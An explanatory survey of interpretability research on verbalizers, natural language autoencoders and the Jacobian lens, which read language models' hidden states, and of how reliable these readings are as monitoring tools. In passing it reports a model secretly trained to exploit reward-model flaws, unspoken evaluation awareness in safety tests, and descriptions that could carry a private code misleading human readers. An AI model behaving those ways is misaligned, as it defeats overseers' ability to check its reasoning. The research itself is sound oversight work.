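Verbalizers can answer in sentences instead of single tokens. One kind, the activation oracle, answers questions about another model's hidden states. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) explains how researchers build one. They copy the model they want to study and add a small set of trainable weights to the copy. They run the original model on some text, record its hidden states, and insert these into the copy's prompt at placeholder positions, next to a question in English. They then train the copy to write the known answer.

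The inserted state h must not overwhelm the oracle's own vector r, so the oracle rescales it:

r′ = r + ‖r‖ h / ‖h‖

The training questions cover, for example, hidden instructions or the words just before or after the state. Researchers need to know the answers to train an oracle, so they can't train it directly on questions about thoughts that nobody has decoded yet.

Natural language autoencoders avoid the need for labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe versions that they built at Anthropic for several Claude models. An autoencoder has two halves, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns a hidden state h into a short text z, and the reconstructor R turns the text back into a vector. Training minimises the distance between the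 two vectors:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Training starts with a warm-up in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads pieces of text and lists the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write these lists from the hidden state at the end of each text, and the reconstructor learns to predict the hidden state from the list. When the researchers skipped the warm-up in early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text even though reconstruction improved.

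The researchers then use reinforcement learning, with GRPO for the open models. GRPO makes descriptions with above-average rewards more likely. The reward for a description is −‖h − R(z)‖². Meanwhile, the reconstructor keeps learning to turn the new descriptions into accurate vectors. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from moving too far from its starting behaviour.

To measure success, the researchers compare the error with that of always guessing the average state h̄:

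variance explained = 1 − L / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

The warm-up usually gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8. The reward doesn't measure whether a description is true, only how well the autoencoder's own reconstructor can recover the vector from it. *Translating Neuralese* instead chose the phrase that would give a listener the same belief as the original message.

### What the autoencoders recovered

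Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". At the line break, the verbalizer's description already mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to end the second line with "rabbit". To test whether this plan mattered, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and they added the difference to the model's hidden state:

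h′ = h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖, where Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text)

With α large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes, though the change worked cleanly only about half the time. This shows that the description captured something that affects the output, but adding a vector related to "mouse" might simply make the model more likely to write "mouse".

Another experiment avoids this problem. The prompt asked for an odd number but revealed that even numbers earned a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and applied the difference, the model gave odd answers more often than it did with a random vector. Neither word names a number, so the edit must have worked through something closer to its meaning. However, the behaviour was fragile and did not appear reproducible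 through Anthropic's public interface.

The descriptions also helped researchers find out why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. That language appeared in the descriptions long before the model wrote in it, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

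In safety tests, the descriptions sometimes mentioned that the model was being evaluated when the model had not written this itself. The researchers sampled 50 positions from each response and counted the response as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions did. More than 5% of responses showed awareness in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of these 10 the model never wrote that it was being evaluated. The rate for ordinary coding sessions was 4%. The measured rate of awareness rose when the researchers steered the model towards such awareness and fell when they steered it away.

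### Invented details

Many of the verbalizer's specific claims are false. For one text about Korean historical records, the description named a historical work that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names, quotations and other details, and that claims repeated at neighbouring positions were more reliable. They advise users to read descriptions for themes and to confirm important findings with other methods.

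The reconstructor is little help in detecting false claims. On average, removing a true claim damaged reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims. The share of false claims also stayed roughly constant during reinforcement learning, while the quality of the writing declined. These checks cover only claims about the input text. Overseers most need claims about what the model was planning, which nobody can check in the same way.

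An autoencoder can also reconstruct hidden states well from descriptions that are almost entirely false. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner that used deliberately implausible warm-up examples. The resulting autoencoder explained nearly as much of the variance as the ordinary version (0.68 versus 0.70), but judges found far fewer of its claims plausible (0.7% versus 7.6%). The warm-up therefore has a lasting effect on what the descriptions claim but barely changes the reconstruction score.

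### Could the verbalizer have guessed?

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested whether verbalizers reveal anything beyond the input text (*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, 2026, first posted in September 2025). They used a trained verbalizer similar to an activation oracle and a simpler method, Patchscopes, which inserts hidden states into a model without training it to read them. They asked about six kinds of fact, such as the currency of a country mentioned in the text. For comparison, they had the same underlying model answer from the text alone.

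| Model | Trained verbalizer | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

They then trained another model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's hidden states. Answering from the reconstructed text also gave an average of 64%. A verbalizer could therefore do well by recovering the text and answering the question itself. When the researchers made the two models' knowledge differ, the verbalizer often answered from its own knowledge, including facts the model under study had never learned.

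These results show that the benchmarks can't establish that a verbalizer reads a model's reasoning, though some verbalizers might. The problem is serious for latent thoughts. On the pens problem, a verbalizer might recover "3 boxes of 4 pens" from a vector, multiply the numbers and report that the model is thinking of 12. As with a powerful probe, the verbalizer might have done a calculation that the model never did.

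The same question applies to one of the autoencoders' best results. Other researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about flaws in reward models, and then trained it to exploit those flaws secretly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the autoencoders to audit this model, and AI agents with an autoencoder could find the cause of its behavior without seeing the training data. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the same altered model, so its weights also contained knowledge from the documents. That knowledge is useful to an auditor wherever it comes from, but its appearance in a description doesn't prove that it was in the hidden state.

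In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing reported stronger evidence, in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, that descriptions can add something beyond the text. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess the age of a blogger, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. It answered from either the text or an autoencoder's descriptions of its hidden states, and was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question.

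Qwen seems to encode these facts without being able to report them directly. But the verbalizer was trained on summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, so it may have learned to detect features that Qwen would miss. A version of Qwen trained to write the same summaries from the text would be a better comparison.

### Words that an oracle learns to leave out

A verbalizer can also miss content that is clearly present. Bersia and Gaintseva trained copies of Qwen3-8B to keep a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", while giving hints about it or refusing to reveal it. They then trained oracles on the hidden states of these models. An oracle trained on the "leaf" model became worse at detecting "leaf", though it might be expected to specialize in that word.

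For the models that gave hints and had trained only on the secret-word game, the results were:

| Oracle's training | Names the exact word | Gives the word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, with no secret | 94% | 99% |
| Model with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| Model with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

When the oracle failed to name the secret word, a linear probe could still find it inside the oracle. The logit lens showed the word being suppressed in the layers leading to the oracle's answer. The hidden states therefore contained the word, and the error came from the oracle. With models trained to refuse, all the oracles did worse and differed less from one another.

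The secret word was present throughout the oracle's training but seldom helped answer the training questions, which may be why the oracle learned to ignore it. If so, an oracle trained on a latent reasoning model could learn to ignore anything that appears in most of that model's thoughts, such as a persistent goal.

### A private code in English words

The two halves of an autoencoder train together, so they could develop their own meanings for ordinary words. Denamganaï proves that a reconstruction score can't detect this. Let σ be a rule that replaces each text with another and can be reversed. If the verbalizer writes σ(z) instead of z, and the reconstructor first reverses the rule, then

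R(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = R(z)

so the reconstruction is exactly as good as before. For example, the verbalizer could write "copyright" whenever the state concerns a trademark, and the reconstructor could learn to read "copyright" as "trademark". The score would stay the same, but a person reading the description would be misled.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which makes a code based on exact wording or order unlikely. A code that consistently used one concept to stand for another could survive all three changes, though, because a paraphrase of "copyright" still means copyright.

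Denamganaï tested for such a code in released autoencoders for two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. If an autoencoder's two halves share a private code, a reconstructor from the other autoencoder should do worse with its descriptions. For Qwen, the outside reconstructor did as well as the original. For Gemma, the original did better in some tests, which suggests that its two halves developed some conventions of their own.

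A private code still didn't explain why the descriptions were hard to use. Denamganaï gave a judge, another language model, a description and up to nine short accounts of a conversation. One was true, and the others each changed one or two claims, such as "time-traveling" in place of "reality-shifting". The score is

gain = (A − F) / (1 − F)

where A is the share of false accounts that the judge ranks below the true one, and F is the same share when the description comes from a different conversation. If F is 0.56 and A is 0.615, the gain is 0.055 / 0.44, or about 12%. This was the judge's gain from the autoencoder's descriptions for Qwen. For Gemma it was about 25%. With the conversation itself, the gain was 92% to 100%. An activation oracle's answers gave 19% for Gemma, and a list of the logit lens's top 30 tokens gave at most 7%.

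The descriptions worked much better for identifying which conversation a state came from than for distinguishing a true account from a similar false one. This fits the training, which never requires a description to rule out an alternative. But each description covered a single hidden state near the end of the conversation, and that state may not have contained every detail. The oracle also received only a general request to describe the text, so the experiment didn't test how well it could answer specific questions.

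### Reasoning that the text does not reveal

In a second test, Denamganaï checked whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which a reader cannot tell from the conversation alone. A linear probe detected this information in the hidden state, but the autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint. The judge could recover little of this information from any of the three tools.

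Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B. In a list of 31 questions, a black square marked the correct answer to the first 30 and a wrong answer to the last. When the model chose the wrong answer, they removed the misleading mark to see whether its answer changed. A judge then had to tell from the descriptions whether the mark had caused the wrong answer. Performance improved during the first 100 of 500 rounds of reinforcement learning but not afterward, and a better autoencoder design didn't help.

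They suggest that hidden states may contain little information about how the model would have behaved with a different prompt. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which autoencoders and other tools predicted that behavior no better than a baseline that read only the transcript. Denamganaï's probe result points to a different explanation, at least for his models and hints, because the hidden states contained the information and the descriptions left it out.

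Longer training also made some descriptions less useful. Bazzani and Mossing told Qwen to answer maths problems immediately and checked whether the descriptions mentioned a plausible solution method. Scores rose early in training, then fell even though reconstruction kept improving. The descriptions may have lost details about the method and gained others that helped more with reconstruction. A high score would not prove that the model had used the method described, because the judge assessed only whether the method was plausible.

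Rewarding true claims for the last 50 rounds made the descriptions considerably more accurate. But when the researchers applied this reward throughout training, the verbalizer learned to make vague claims that were hard to get wrong. In a version that received 12 consecutive hidden states, the longest passage copied word for word from the text averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. Copying can help reconstruction without revealing anything about the model's reasoning.

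### The Jacobian lens

These failures might suggest that a model's real reasoning lies far from words. In July 2026, Anthropic published evidence to the contrary in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The study introduces the Jacobian lens, which estimates what the remaining layers would do to a hidden state before it decodes the result. A small change δ in the state changes the model's final state by about J δ, where J is a matrix of slopes called the Jacobian. The researchers averaged this matrix over 1,000 texts:

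J = average of ∂h(final layer, t′) / ∂h(current layer, t), for t′ ≥ t

readout = softmax(W J h)

The formula leaves out the usual rescaling. If J is the identity matrix, the result is the ordinary logit lens. Because the average includes later positions t′, a high-ranking token is one that the state tends to make the model write at some point, not necessarily next. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) connects this average to the best possible linear readout. The two would match if hidden states followed a normal distribution. Real states don't, and the layers are not linear, so the lens makes some errors.

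The researchers found the tuned lens less useful because it tended to skip to the output instead of showing intermediate steps.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The Jacobian lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then exchanged the state's components along the directions for "spider" and "ant":

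c = V⁺ h

h′ = h + V (swapped c − c)

Here V contains the two directions, V⁺ is its pseudo-inverse, and c gives the size of each component. If the directions were perpendicular and of length 1, a state with components 5 and 1 would end up with 1 and 5, and the rest of the state would stay the same. After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

On 50 such questions, a swap made the predicted answer the most likely one in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept had its effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model computes the answer from the concept, and that the swap doesn't work only because the "spider" direction already contains some of the answer 8.

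### How much of the reasoning is close to words

The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of a hidden state that they can build from a few of the lens's directions. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. To test how much it matters, they found a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens, split each direction in two, and repeated the swaps on 90 questions.

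| Part of the concept swapped | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| Inside the J-space | 61% |
| Outside the J-space | 28% |
| Outside, with the concept's J-space components held fixed | 6% |

Most of the effect of changes outside the J-space disappeared when the researchers stopped those changes from altering the J-space in later layers. The states closest to words therefore seem to carry most of this kind of reasoning. The researchers chose the lens's directions for their effect on words, so some influence on the output was inevitable. But swapping "spider" for "ant" made the model write the number of legs an ant has, not the word "ant", which shows that later computation used the concept.

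Much of what the model does doesn't depend on the J-space. When the researchers removed its ten strongest components at each position, the model's performance fell sharply on multi-step questions but barely changed on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text. Performance on maths problems also fell much less when the model could write out its reasoning. A model that can't write down its steps may have to keep them in these readable states.

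That is encouraging for latent reasoning models that start from ordinary language models. But the study examined only models that produce text, and number words were among the concepts for which swaps worked least well. The model may calculate with small numbers in some other form, which would make the lens less useful for the arithmetic problems that most studies of latent thoughts use. The intermediate values in larger sums were readable, though. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens on Opus 4.5 showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers.

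In the same study, when the model was asked for the opposite of the Chinese word for "small", the lens showed "big" in English. The researchers swapped "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer", and the Chinese answer changed from "big" to "long". This shows that the model uses the content the lens decodes, but it doesn't settle which language, if any, that content belongs to. It could be a shared concept that lies close to an English word.

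**A readable word can affect the model's output in one task and not in another.** The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its hidden states. The swap changed the model's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but the model still used Spanish when they asked it to continue the passage. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in both tasks, so an overseer reading it during the continuation task would have seen a correct word that the model wasn't using.

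Other tests of the lens have given mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested it on a model known to have unspoken awareness of being evaluated. Readouts taken just before the response were scored on how well they predicted a marker that the model would emit, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The median score was 0.531 for Anthropic's version of the lens, 0.717 for a version with a larger word list, and 0.632 for an activation oracle.

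*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applied the Jacobian lens to looped models. When one model was describing a sport without naming it, the lens gave the sport's name a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens returned fragments of punctuation. In Huginn, even the logit lens found the right word, though weakly. Lu and colleagues, however, found that the logit lens returned almost no numbers after Huginn's last repeated layer. The two studies used different prompts, so Huginn's states may be more readable for some kinds of content than for others.

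### Errors in the reader and errors in the model

A false reading can come from the language prior of either the verbalizer or the model under study. The verbalizer has learned to write plausible English, so it may fill gaps with invented details or answer from its own knowledge. The model under study may have learned to produce word-like states that it doesn't use for the task, like "Spanish" in the continued passage. Researchers can separate these causes by changing the verbalizer and the hidden state independently.

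| Check | If the verbalizer supplied the content | If the model stores the content but does not use it |
|---|---|---|
| Train a second verbalizer from a different model | The descriptions often disagree | The descriptions usually agree |
| Fit a simple probe for the content | The probe fails | The probe succeeds |
| Keep the question but replace the hidden state | The content may stay the same | The content changes with the state |
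| Change the content in the hidden state and let the model continue | The answer does not change as predicted | The answer does not change as predicted |

The last check shows that the reading is misleading, but not why. The first check can also fail if both verbalizers learned from similar text and make the same guess. An omission can be attributed to the verbalizer if a probe finds the missing content and changing that content affects the answer.

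Training a model's hidden states away from natural language should reduce the second kind of error, since the states would resemble words less often, but it could make the first kind worse. A verbalizer trained on ordinary text will probably still describe an unfamiliar state in fluent English, and the wording may not show that the description is a guess. In experiments by Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, a Ministral verbalizer trained on Llama's hidden states answered at most 20% of questions correctly in any category, even though a Llama verbalizer did well on the same states.

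### A verbalizer tried on latent thoughts

The one direct trial, in *Latent reasoning oracles research notes*, fits this concern. The oracle for CODI's latent thoughts was trained to predict the final answer, predict how removing a thought would affect the answer, and guess the original prompt. When asked what the model was thinking about, the oracle replied that it was thinking "72", the answer to the problem. The author suspects that the oracle learned little except how to predict answers, because its training tasks depended on them so heavily.

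When the author decoded the vectors directly through the vocabulary, numbers and operations from the gold trace were much more likely than incorrect ones. This simpler method recovered steps that the oracle's fluent translations missed, so the oracle caused at least part of the error. But this was an informal experiment with one small model, and a better choice of training tasks might produce a better oracle.

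An autoencoder wouldn't need such tasks, but its warm-up would be a problem. Claude can summarise the words that led to a hidden state in ordinary text, but for a latent thought it could summarise only the question or the gold trace. Training on summaries of the gold trace would teach the verbalizer to describe the expected steps whether or not the thought contained them, and training on summaries of the question might teach it to repeat the question.

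Researchers could adapt Bazzani and Mossing's check for copying as a control for latent thoughts. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, and it explained 0.64 of the variance, compared with about 0.8 for the autoencoder that received 12 hidden states. Researchers could similarly give a second reconstructor only the question and measure how much the description adds. They could then edit the description and apply the difference to the thought. On the pens problem, changing "12 pens" to "15 pens" should change the answer from 10 to 13.
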